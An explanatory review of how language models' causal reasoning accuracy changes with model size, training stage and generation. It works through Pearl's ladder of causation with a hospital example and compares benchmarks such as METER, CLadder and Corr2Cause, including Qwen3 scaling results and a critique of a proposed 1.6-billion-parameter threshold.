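# How causal reasoning appears in language models as they grow and train

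## What causal reasoning tests ask and how a threshold is defined

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as why a patient recovered, what a price rise would do to sales, or whether a fire would have spread had someone shut the door. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. Developers don't build a theory of cause and effect into them, yet some LLMs answer causal questions correctly while others do no better than guessing. Performance varies with the model's size, how long its developers trained it, and what kind of training came last.

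Researchers test causal reasoning in language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The models tested range from about a third of a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) to several hundred billion. A model may do well on one causal benchmark and fail another, and differences in what the benchmarks test explain much of this apparent contradiction.

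### The ladder of causation in one example

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies most of these tests, sorts causal questions into three levels. He and Dana Mackenzie presented them in *The Book of Why* (2018) as the ladder of causation, and each level is a rung. The first rung, association, concerns what we see: how likely is recovery among people who took the drug? Intervention, the second, concerns what happens if we act: how likely is recovery if we give everyone the drug? The third rung is the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise: this patient took the drug and recovered, but would she have recovered without it? Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, write the rungs as three probabilities:

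- Association: P(Y | X = x)
- Intervention: P(Y | do(X = x))
- Counterfactual: P(Y_{X=x} | X = x′, Y = y′)

The vertical bar means "given". The notation do(X = x) means someone sets X to x from outside, so X's usual causes no longer affect X. Y_{X=x} is the value Y would have had if X had been x.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients. Let Z = 1 stand for severe illness, X = 1 for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery. Half the patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The chances of recovery are as follows.

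| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness (Z = 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mild illness (Z = 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten points in both rows. In a group of 1,000 patients, 500 take the drug. Of these, 400 are severe cases, of whom 200 recover, and 100 are mild cases, of whom 90 recover, so the recovery rate is 290 out of 500, or 0.58. The untreated group has 100 severe cases, of whom 40 recover, and 400 mild cases, of whom 320 recover, so its rate is 360 out of 500, or 0.72. If we look only at who took the drug and who recovered, the drug seems to lower the recovery rate by fourteen points.

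If the hospital treated all 1,000, then 250 severe and 450 mild patients would recover, or 0.70. If it treated nobody, 200 and 400 would, or 0.60. The difference between those two figures is the average treatment effect (ATE), here +0.10. So the sign flips between the first rung and the second, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Written out for the treated side, the two calculations look almost the same:

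- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

Both lines average the same two recovery rates, but with different weights. The first line uses the share of severe cases among the people who got the drug. The second uses the share among all patients, because severity no longer affects who gets treated once the hospital treats everyone. Severity here is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and reweighting by severity in this way is called back-door adjustment.

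Whether to adjust for Z depends on the causal graph, the diagram of arrows from causes to effects, which the numbers alone do not determine. Adjustment is right in this case because the arrows run from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. Suppose instead that Z were a complication that the drug tends to cause, so that the first arrow ran from X to Z, and that there were no hidden common causes. Every figure in the table could stay the same, but the overall effect of treatment would be 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14, which means the drug would be harmful. A person or model that applies the adjustment formula by rote gets this second case wrong.

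A structural causal model (SCM) puts the graph and the numbers into one object. As Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, define it, an SCM has a set of variables inside the model, a set of background variables outside it, a function that assigns each inside variable its value from its direct causes and its background input, and a probability distribution over the background. For the hospital, let U_Z, U_X and U_Y be independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

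- Z = 1 if U_Z is below 0.5
- X = 1 if U_X is below 0.8 for a severe case, or below 0.2 for a mild one
- Y = 1 if U_Y is below the recovery rate in the table for that patient's X and Z

To apply do(X = 1), delete the second line, write X = 1 in its place and run the rest as before. (Chen and colleagues generate many of their test questions from SCMs of just this shape, in which a variable takes the value 1 when a random number falls below a level fixed by its causes.)

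The third rung needs one more operation. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the procedure as inference backwards followed by calculation forwards. For example, if a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, we can infer backwards that her U_Y is below 0.5. We then change her treatment to X = 0, keep her U_Y the same, and calculate forwards. Without the drug, she recovers only if U_Y is below 0.4. Four fifths of the range from 0 to 0.5 lies below 0.4, so 80% of such patients would have recovered anyway.

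The 80% figure assumes that treatment never harms. The third line of the SCM uses the same random number with and without the drug, so anyone who would recover untreated would also recover treated. If severe patients without the drug instead recovered when U_Y is 0.6 or above, their recovery rate would still be 0.4, and no clinical trial could tell the two models apart. But nobody who recovers with the drug would have recovered without it, so the answer would drop from 80% to zero. Without the no-harm assumption, the data allow any value from zero to 80%. Some of the formal questions in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* reflect this by asking for a lower or upper bound on the probability of necessity, which data can determine, rather than its value. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the treatment, given that both occurred.

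### Recalling a cause and computing an effect

A model can say that smoking causes lung cancer just because its training text contains the statement many times. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a causal answer can draw on: general knowledge, the evidence in a passage, and formal rules. In its example of the first, a man falls unconscious, and the reader must decide whether the cause was an assailant hitting him on the head or taking his wallet. The second example is a passage saying that the band Godflesh missed the opening concert of a tour because of permit issues, which a reader could not work out from general knowledge. The third gives probabilities for an imaginary household in which a husband sets an alarm clock 77% of the time. The alarm rings in 76% of the cases where he sets it and 26% of those where he does not, and the question is whether it is more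 likely to ring than not. General knowledge does not help here, so the reader has to calculate 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23, which is about 0.645.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) makes a related distinction between general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, and questions about causes in a particular situation, such as whether long-term smoking caused a patient's cancer.

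Recalling a causal fact and computing a causal effect are different tasks, and one right answer often does not show which of them a model performed. Someone who knew nothing of the hospital's figures but believed that drugs generally help would correctly say that treating everyone raises recovery. Someone who read the figures carefully but stopped at the first rung would say the opposite. On a yes/no question about this hospital, the guess would therefore score better than the half-finished calculation. Only a varied set of questions, including some with harmful drugs and some with unfamiliar variables, could distinguish recall from calculation.

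**Everyday causes.** COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), which Roemmele and colleagues published in 2011, is the oldest test in common use. Each of its 1,000 items gives a short premise and two possible causes or effects. E-CARE, which Du and colleagues published in 2022, has more than 21,000 items of the same sort, each with an explanation of why the causal link holds. Chen and colleagues use those explanations in a separate task where the model must write the explanation itself. CRASS, by Frohberg and Binder (2022), tests counterfactuals. In a typical item, a woman sees a fire, and the model must choose what would have happened if she had touched it. The four options are that this is not possible, that she would have seen fire, that she would have been burned and that she would not have been burned.

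In all three, the question gives a sentence or two and the reader has to supply the causal knowledge. CRASS questions are on the third rung because they are worded as counterfactuals, but a reader can answer the one about the fire just by knowing that fire burns. Zhao and colleagues similarly object that a typical CRASS item changes a single premise, so a high score does not show that a model can handle long situations with several interacting events.

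METER pairs each short passage with three questions, one for each level. Each question has five options and must be answered from evidence in the passage.

**Causes from correlations.** *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test that uses abstract variables so that models can't rely on everyday knowledge. Each problem describes a closed system, meaning one with no hidden variables, whose variables have names like A, B and C. It lists which of them correlate and which are independent, then states a causal claim, and the model must judge whether the claim follows. Suppose A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C. Only one graph fits, with arrows from A and C to B, so the claim "A directly causes B" is valid. Now suppose A and C do correlate, but become independent once B is known. Three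 graphs fit: a chain from A through B to C, the same chain reversed, and a fork in which B causes both A and C. The claim is invalid because A directly causes B in only one of them.

To build the benchmark, Jin and colleagues generated every distinct graph of two to six variables and grouped together the graphs that imply the same pattern of correlations. They marked a claim valid only when it held in every graph of its group. The resulting 207,972 items cover six relations, including direct cause, indirect cause and the existence of a common cause. Under this strict rule, only 18.57% of the claims are valid, and none are valid when there are only two variables. A model that always answered "invalid" would be right about 81% of the time.

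**Effects from a stated model.** CLadder (Zhijing Jin et al., 2023) comes closest to the hospital example. It has roughly 10,000 yes/no questions spread over the three rungs. *RE-IMAGINE*, a 2025 paper on generating reasoning tests, lists the parts of an item as a causal graph of two-valued variables, a query, a program that computes the answer from the graph and query, and a template that turns them into English. In one item, a husband sets the alarm 74% of the time. The probability that he sets it and it rings is 51%, and the probability that he doesn't set it and it rings is 9%. The question is whether ringing is less likely when he has set it. The alarm rings with probability 0.51/0.74, or about 0.69, when he has set it and 0.09/0.26, or about 0.35, when he hasn't, so the answer is no.

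Other CLadder questions need no arithmetic. One gives only the graph, in which the husband affects both his wife and the alarm, and the wife affects the alarm. It asks whether we should measure the husband's effect on the alarm by separating cases according to what his wife does. The answer is no, because part of his effect passes through her, just as part of the drug's effect passes through the complications it causes.

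Chen and colleagues included several of these benchmarks in their collection, CaLM, and added new questions, some of which require a probability to four decimal places. One of them is about how the amount of sleep before an exam affects performance in a course when hours of study affect both. The solution is a back-door adjustment, as in the hospital example, with study hours in place of severity.

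| Test | What the question supplies | What the answer takes | Answer format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, e-CARE | An everyday event | Knowledge of its likely cause or effect | One of two options | 50% |
| CRASS | An event and a changed premise | Knowledge of what would follow | One of four options | 25% |
| METER | A passage | Evidence from the passage | One of five options | 20% |
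| Corr2Cause | Correlations and independences | Checking a claim against every graph that fits | Valid or invalid | 50% by coin toss, about 81% by always answering "invalid" |
| CLadder | A causal graph, usually with probabilities | Choosing and carrying out the right calculation | Yes or no | 50% |
| CaLM, numerical questions | A causal graph with probabilities | The same, to an exact value | A number to four decimals | About 0% |

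These tests do not all define the rungs in the same way. METER's lowest level is finding a cause expressed in the passage, whereas Pearl's is the conditional probability P(Y | X = x). Chen and colleagues add a rung 0 for questions about which causal links exist. Zhao and colleagues point out that "intervention" in the reading-based tests means a new action within a story, not a manipulation of the process that generates the data.

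A question on a high rung can still require only a simple calculation. One counterfactual question in CaLM asks whether children of high-income parents would have been more likely to have poor health if their parents' income had been low. It gives the probability of poor health as 0.1112 with high income and 0.2617 with low income. Nothing in the graph confounds income and health, so the expected answer is the first probability minus the second, or −0.1505. A model that could only subtract would answer this third-rung question correctly but fail the second-rung question about the hospital.

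For these reasons, there is no single size or moment at which language models "acquire" causal reasoning. Scores vary widely even for one model within one rung. Averaged over several prompt wordings, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 76.9% on the counterfactual questions that Chen and colleagues drew from CRASS and CLadder, but 14.5% on the bounds for the probability of necessity.

### The stages of training

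Whether a model passes such a test can depend on factors including its size and its training, which happens in stages.

A **base model** is a model that has completed only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns only to predict text. Developers often save copies of the model during this stage, called **checkpoints**. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints on the same questions to see when an ability appears during pretraining, with the size of the model held fixed.

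**Instruction tuning** is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that trains a model further on instructions paired with good responses. It turns a program that continues text into one that does what the user asks. A base model, which has not had this training, may respond to a multiple-choice question by writing another one. Testers can get around this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. Yu and Zhou score CLadder this way, counting whichever of "yes" and "no" is more likely to be the first word of the reply as the model's answer.

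In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people compare alternative responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the human judgement with an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Causal questions suit this method when they come from a known structural causal model (SCM). Astorga and colleagues write SCMs as computer programs, run them to obtain the correct answer to each query, and reward the language model according to whether its answer is correct.

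**Chain of thought** is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. For the hospital question, it might consist of the two recovery rates, the weights and the sum. Users can ask for it in the prompt, and developers can train models to produce it unprompted. Comparing a model that writes out its steps with one that answers directly therefore mixes a difference in ability with a difference in how much reasoning each was allowed to write.

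### Emergence, thresholds and chance

Abilities that appear as models grow are usually called emergent. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that one cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They describe performance that stays near the level of random guessing until scale reaches a critical point, then rises well above that level. Scale here means mainly the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training.

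This definition can be adapted to training time by calling an ability emergent if less trained models lack it and more trained ones have it. The change need not be sudden, since an ability that grew by one point with every doubling of size would also be absent in the smallest models and present in the largest. Wei and colleagues mostly had sharp jumps in mind, and researchers have since disputed how many of those jumps result from how the tests are scored.

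They were careful, though, not to tie an ability to a fixed model size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, rose sharply above chance on a test of simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA, a Google family, needed 68 billion. Better training data can lower the size at which an ability appears. Failure at the largest available size also doesn't show that a larger model would fail. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance up to 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no significant change of design, later scored above chance.

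A threshold is the model size or training point at which a score first passes a stated level. It depends on both the test and the level, so a reported threshold is incomplete without them. "Above chance" is a common but weak level, and it depends on the number of questions. CRASS has 274 items, so a model that guesses at random will quite often score four or five points away from the expected 25%.

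Comparing levels across tests requires some allowance for guessing. The simplest is the chance-corrected score:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this corrected scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 on CLadder's yes/no questions, 0.47 on CRASS, which has four options, and 0.50 on METER, which has five. It stays at about 0.60 when the answer is a number to four decimals. A corrected score of 0.5 requires 75% accuracy on a yes/no test, 62.5% with four options, 60% with five and 50% on an exact numerical question. A researcher who sets the threshold at 60% raw accuracy on every test therefore requires a much lower corrected score on CLadder than on METER, and could report that a harder ability appeared at a smaller model size.

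The correction assumes that a model without the ability spreads its guesses evenly, but real models often do not. Chen and colleagues found that some models give the same answer to every question, which sometimes produces a misleadingly high accuracy. On Corr2Cause, a model that always answers "invalid" is right 81% of the time. Setting chance at 50% gives this model a corrected score of 0.63, which looks like a substantial ability, while setting chance at 81% gives it a score of 0. A threshold stated in plain accuracy on such a lopsided benchmark could therefore mark only the size at which models start answering "invalid" more often.

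## How accuracy changes with size within one model family

Larger models tend to be newer, and they often come from companies with more data and better training methods. Comparing large and small models therefore mixes the effect of size on causal reasoning with the effects of these confounders, the same problem as judging the hospital drug from its records. When Chen and colleagues grouped models from different makers by size, they found no consistent rise in accuracy, particularly between 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

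Comparing models within one family removes much of this confusion. A family is a set of models that one developer builds in several sizes, with similar but rarely identical designs and training data. The fullest results on causal reasoning come from Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a rival open family, Qwen3 models were trained on the outputs of Qwen's largest model, a method called distillation. Distillation probably makes the small models better than ordinary training would. If so, the gap between small and large Qwen3 models understates the effect of size in a family trained without distillation.

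### Qwen3 on three rungs

The Qwen3 results come from METER, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026. It has 4,145 passages of about 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with one question per rung. Because the three questions share a passage, a difference between rungs can't come from one rung having longer or more obscure texts. Li and colleagues call the lowest rung "discovery".

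The table shows accuracy for prompts with no worked examples and no request to reason step by step. The scores in brackets are corrected for chance, which is 20%.

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 64.5% (0.56) | 31.3% (0.14) | 25.9% (0.07) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.0% (0.84) | 53.5% (0.42) | 43.3% (0.29) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 86.3% (0.83) | 64.5% (0.56) | 51.4% (0.39) |
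| Qwen3, 14 billion | 88.0% (0.85) | 67.5% (0.59) | 52.1% (0.40) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 87.3% (0.84) | 71.5% (0.64) | 61.1% (0.51) |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% (0.91) | 82.2% (0.78) | 72.1% (0.65) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% (0.92) | 81.9% (0.77) | 73.1% (0.66) |
| Humans | 95.8% (0.95) | 92.8% (0.91) | 91.0% (0.89) |

Qwen3's accuracy on discovery stops improving early. The models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters both score about 87%. Higher scores are possible on this test, since Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, reaches 93.5%. On the two upper rungs, Qwen3 keeps improving with size, gaining about 18 points on each between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters.

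The next table shows the smallest Qwen3 model that passes each of three accuracy lines.

| Accuracy required | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| 60% | 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| 70% | 4 billion | 32 billion | None |

Whichever accuracy cutoff we choose, models reach it first on discovery and last on counterfactuals as they grow. But raising the cutoff from 50% to 60% increases the size needed for counterfactuals from 8 billion parameters to 32 billion. The 8-billion model only narrowly passes 50%, though it also passes under the three other prompt styles that Li and colleagues tried, while the 4-billion model stays below 45% under all of them.

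Even the smallest model beats chance on every rung. It scores 25.9% on counterfactuals, well above the 20% expected from guessing, since the standard error of a guessed score over 4,145 questions is only about 0.6 points. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, its score fell to 21.0%, which guessing could explain.

That drop also explains why the gains are larger when the models write out a chain of thought than when they answer directly. Li and colleagues report that, with a chain of thought, accuracy rises from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model by 49.5 points on intervention questions and 41.8 on counterfactual questions. With direct answers, the gains are 40.3 and 35.2 points. On intervention questions, writing out the reasoning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 31.3% to 24.8% and raised the largest model's from 71.5% to 74.4%.

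None of the models Li and colleagues tested matched people on intervention or counterfactual questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro trailed the human score by two or three points on discovery, about 11 on intervention and 18 or 19 on counterfactuals. Worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%. The human scores come from five students with a background in language processing, who answered the questions for 100 randomly chosen passages. These scores could be off by a few points, but not by enough to close the counterfactual gap.

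### What the larger models do better

Li and colleagues designed the wrong options to fall into four categories:

- a true statement from the passage that has no causal link to the question
- a claim that the passage does not support
- a claim that contradicts the passage or the question
- a claim that swaps cause and effect

On discovery questions, 55% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's errors were true but irrelevant statements. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car crashes because its brakes fail, but a model instead picks the fact that the car was driving on Main Street. Unsupported claims were the most common error on intervention questions (39%) and counterfactual questions (37%). Contradictions rose from 6% of errors on discovery questions to 34% on counterfactual questions. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, made fewer errors but showed a similar shift, with unsupported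 claims reaching 51% of its counterfactual errors.

They interpret this shift as a loss of faithfulness to the passage. To test this, they marked the words in 500 passages that a reader needs to answer the questions, then blocked the direct connections between those words and the answer options in the first 24 layers of the 4-billion-parameter model. Discovery accuracy fell from 83% to 58%. Intervention accuracy stayed at about 53%, which suggests the model had been answering those questions without much use of the evidence. The blocking was incomplete because information from the evidence could still reach the options through other words in the prompt.

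In a second experiment, the prompt also included the relevant words from the passage, copied out as a separate item. If small models failed mainly because they couldn't find the evidence, this should have helped them a lot. On counterfactual questions, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.4%, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8% without the copied text. So finding the right sentence accounts for little of the larger model's advantage. The larger model may be better at working out what would follow from a change, or it may just be better at guessing which outcome the question writer thought likely.

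### Questions that a model wrote

The second possibility is serious because a language model wrote the questions. Li and colleagues took cause-and-effect pairs from four existing collections of news stories and Wikipedia text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then invented the interventions and counterfactuals, wrote the correct answers to them, and wrote the wrong options for all three rungs. Student annotators edited the results and voted on which items to keep.

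One of the sample items that Li and colleagues print shows the kind of error METER can contain. The passage says that Aimery of Cyprus may have adopted the title of king around April or May 1196, "because" Pope Celestine already called him king in a letter that December. The discovery question is why Aimery adopted the title. The official answer is the Pope's letter, which came at least seven months later and so can't have been the cause. In the passage, "because" introduces the historian's evidence for the date. Another option has the events in a sensible order, with Aimery's new title leading the Pope to call him king, but METER counts it as wrong, so a model that reasoned well would lose the point on this item.

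An early step in building the benchmark may have let in errors of this kind. Li and colleagues showed each pair of events, without its passage, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model, and kept the pair only if none of the three identified a causal link. This removes causal links that a model could recall from training, which makes comparisons between sizes fairer because larger models can recall more of these. But pairs wrongly labelled as causal would also pass the filter, and only the later human checks could remove them.

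The upper-rung questions about Aimery have a different weakness, which is that each has more than one plausible answer. In the intervention question, the Pope decrees that the new Catholic prelates must share their income with the Greek Orthodox bishops whose property they had seized. The official answer is that the prelates will use the payments to pressure the bishops into accepting their authority. Another option is a popular revolt in support of the bishops, and the passage doesn't settle which is more likely. In the counterfactual question, the Pope calls Aimery only "Lord of Cyprus", and the official answer is that Aimery would have had to make concessions to the new archdiocese. A rival option is that he would have sought a royal title from Emperor Henry VI, whose envoys, according to the passage, had just landed in Cyprus.

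On questions like these, a high score means agreeing with Gemini 2.5 Pro about what is plausible. Part of the rise with size could therefore come from larger Qwen3 models agreeing more with Gemini, though this is unlikely to explain all of it. The students matched the official answers more than 90% of the time on all three rungs, so most questions must have an answer that careful readers can find. The largest Qwen3 model still scores 30 points below the students on counterfactuals.

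Small differences between sizes are less reliable. The error counts that Li and colleagues list for the 4-billion-parameter model imply accuracies of about 51% on intervention and 40% on counterfactuals, roughly three points below their main results. The 0.7-point rise on counterfactuals between 8 billion and 14 billion parameters is much smaller than that discrepancy.

### Results from other families

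Two OLMo models show a similar pattern on CLadder, where models must calculate the answer instead of finding it in a passage. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and gave them to models that had probably not seen the benchmark in training. OLMo-3-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.3%, and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 63.9%. After correction for chance, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.28. The two models come from slightly different releases, so size may not explain the whole increase. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports that accuracy on computed queries with nonsense variable names also rose with size, from 15% for the 3-billion-parameter version of the older Qwen2.5 to 22% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

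The larger OLMo model lost its advantage when Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned both OLMo models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on CLadder examples. After 16,000 examples, all four models scored above 94%, having improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues would have expected the 32-billion-parameter model to learn faster than the 3-billion-parameter one if the task required real causal reasoning. They think the models learned superficial patterns in the wording of CLadder's questions, which even a small model can pick up. Comparing model sizes on CLadder therefore means little if some of the models have trained on its data.

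Everyday causal knowledge improves with size in Google's Gemma 4 family. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models often miss that the soup would cool, though both do well when the soup is on the stove. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 61%, while the 31-billion-parameter model did about as well as the people, who averaged 71%.

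So a model of about 30 billion parameters matches people on one causal test and falls 30 points short of them on another. Much of that difference comes from how well people did on each test. Studdiford and Lupyan included scenarios in which the obvious association is wrong, and their participants tended to repeat the same mistakes when they saw a question again. METER's students answered from a text in front of them. A "human level" threshold therefore depends partly on how well people do on the test.

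Size does not help with every causal inference. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) compares models from Meta's older Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, after similar fine-tuning. The models must deduce whether one event caused another from other facts about them. For example, if Ann would have woken even if the alarm had not rung (a negative counterfactual), then the alarm did not cause her waking. The larger models drew such conclusions better than chance, but the 7-billion model did not. If Ann would not have woken without the alarm (a positive counterfactual), then the alarm did cause her waking. On inferences of this kind, all three models stayed at the guessing rate of one in three. Size also made no significant difference when the models inferred causes from the order of events in time or their positions in space, which even the smallest model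 could do.

The Llama 2 result doesn't necessarily contradict the steady rise on METER's counterfactual questions, because the two tasks require opposite inferences. In METER, the model reads a passage describing a causal link and must predict what would have happened under a changed condition. The Llama 2 models are given the counterfactual and must infer the causal link. Although both tasks involve the third rung, progress on one may not bring progress on the other.

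*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks a counterfactual problem into parts and reports how performance on each part improves with size. It tests Qwen-VL models, which handle images and text, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A model first has to identify the variables, such as the treatment, the outcome and any mediator (a variable that carries part of the treatment's effect). In the hospital example, complications that the drug causes would be a mediator. The model then has to work out what values the mediator and the outcome would have taken under a different treatment.

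Accuracy rose modestly from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters, mainly on variables that the problem states openly. The 8-billion model improved more, including on mediators and counterfactual outcomes, but still had large gaps where the mediator was implicit or appeared only in an image. The order is similar in METER, where models become good at finding stated causes before they are large enough to be good at working out the consequences of a change.

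A rise in accuracy can also hide a shift towards accepting more explanations, whether true or false. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) reports that larger models within the Llama and Qwen families recognise more of the true explanations but reject fewer of the false ones.

### Combining stated statistics with raw cases

A model's size may affect how well it obtains the numbers it needs for a causal calculation. Its training text might state that 58% of the hospital's treated patients recovered, or it might contain the records of 500 treated patients, 290 of whom recovered. A person who had studied the records could work out the percentage, but it's less clear that a language model could, since it's trained to predict text and isn't told to count.

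Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, fine-tuned models on data that contained a statistic only implicitly, as a table of survey results does, and then asked for the statistic directly. They also tested whether models could combine explicit and implicit information in the same prompt. Their results suggest that larger models store both kinds of information in some shared way, while smaller models seem less able to combine them.

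This may help explain why smaller models do worse on causal questions that draw on remembered facts. Back-door adjustment in the hospital example needs the recovery rate for each combination of treatment and severity, and a model trained only on individual records may be unable to produce those rates. Combining the two forms yields first-rung quantities, which is not itself causal reasoning, and the model would still have to choose the right adjustment. METER and CLadder supply the evidence or the numbers in the question, so this explanation can't account for much of the rise in accuracy with size on those tests.

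### The claim of a threshold at 1.6 billion parameters

The results above give different thresholds for different tests and rungs, but *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) proposes a single threshold for reasoning in general. The study tested 23 models and identified a critical size of about 1.6 billion parameters, below which models mostly lacked reasoning ability. Its tests covered commonsense questions and logical deduction, so the threshold may not apply to causal questions even if it is correct.

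The figure depends heavily on a comparison between two families. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-2 XL (1.54 billion parameters) scored 19.6%, about what guessing would give. Stable LM 2 (1.6 billion) scored 43.0%. It is only 4% larger, but it appeared five years later, came from a different company, and was trained on far more text. Any of those other differences could explain the jump better than the difference in size. Showing that size was responsible would require models from a single family on both sides of the threshold.

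Other details of the study weaken the idea of a fixed boundary. OpenELM, a family of small models from Apple, did not fit the pattern. On the deduction tests, the size at which models began to succeed differed between rules of logic. Hsiao and Dutta also counted a response as wrong when they could not extract an answer from it, so some of the smallest models may have failed because they didn't follow the answer format. Fine-tuning on worked examples improved models below the proposed threshold, which would be surprising if they had been too small to reason.

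METER does not support a boundary at 1.6 billion parameters for causal questions either. Qwen3's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, already answers 64.5% of discovery questions correctly, while the 4-billion model still answers well under half of counterfactual questions correctly. Li and colleagues tested no size between those two, so accuracy could still jump near 1.6 billion, but only on intervention questions.

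Experiments also suggest that the size a model needs depends on the material it has to reason about. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained only on simple facts, each linking two things by a relation, as in "Paris is the capital of France". Together the facts formed a network with some links missing, which the models had to infer. With long enough training, the smallest model that reached the best possible performance had a stable, finite size. That size grew in proportion to a measure of how complex the network was to search, with about 0.008 bits of complexity per parameter. Larger models did worse on the missing links. The networks were far simpler than ordinary training text, so the 0.008-bit rate can't be applied to Qwen3 or Llama.

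## How accuracy changed across model generations up to 2026

Models in one family differ mainly in size, but successive generations also differ in their training data, their tuning and often how they produce answers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had at most 1.5 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger, and OpenAI later offered instruction-tuned versions of it. GPT-4, released in 2023, had newer data and more tuning, but OpenAI has not published its size. Many models since 2024 also write a long chain of thought before they answer. A better score from a new generation therefore reflects all of these changes together.

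### Judging which of two variables is the cause

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan, 2023) made an early comparison using the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. Each of the 108 pairs consists of two variables, such as the amount of fine aggregate in a concrete mix and the strength of the concrete, and the model has to say which causes the other. *CausalEval*, a review of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), quotes accuracies from the 2023 paper of 81% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 96% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models had been through instruction tuning and RLHF, so the comparison includes no untuned model.

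Language models were already scoring above chance on these pairs by 2022. *LMPriors* (2022) reports 83.5% accuracy for a model that read short descriptions of the variables, against 58.7% for a statistical method that analysed the measurements. The gain from one generation to the next also depends on which pairs are tested. On the event pairs in Chen and colleagues' CaLM benchmark, text-davinci-003 (an instruction-tuned GPT-3) averaged 74.7%, GPT-3.5-turbo 75.2% and GPT-4 79.1%.

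A model that sees only names and descriptions must rely on what it already knows about the subject, such as concrete. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs therefore doesn't imply an ability to infer causes. They add that the collection's creators don't guarantee that all its official answers are correct.

### Corr2Cause from GPT-3 to reasoning models

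Corr2Cause uses abstract variables, so models can't answer from memory in that way. Always answering "invalid" would have been right on 85% of the 2023 test questions, which makes accuracy a poor guide. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the claims a model accepts that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid claims that it accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

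In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) later ran the test on OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie (base model) | 15.2% | 100% | 26.4 | 15.2% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (base model) | 16.6% | 86.6% | 27.8 | 31.6% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 13.4% | 19.0% | 15.7 | 69.0% |
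| GPT-4 | 20.9% | 47.7% | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.3% | 81.8% | 64.6 | 86.0% |
| o3-mini | 70.2% | 62.8% | 66.3 | 90.1% |
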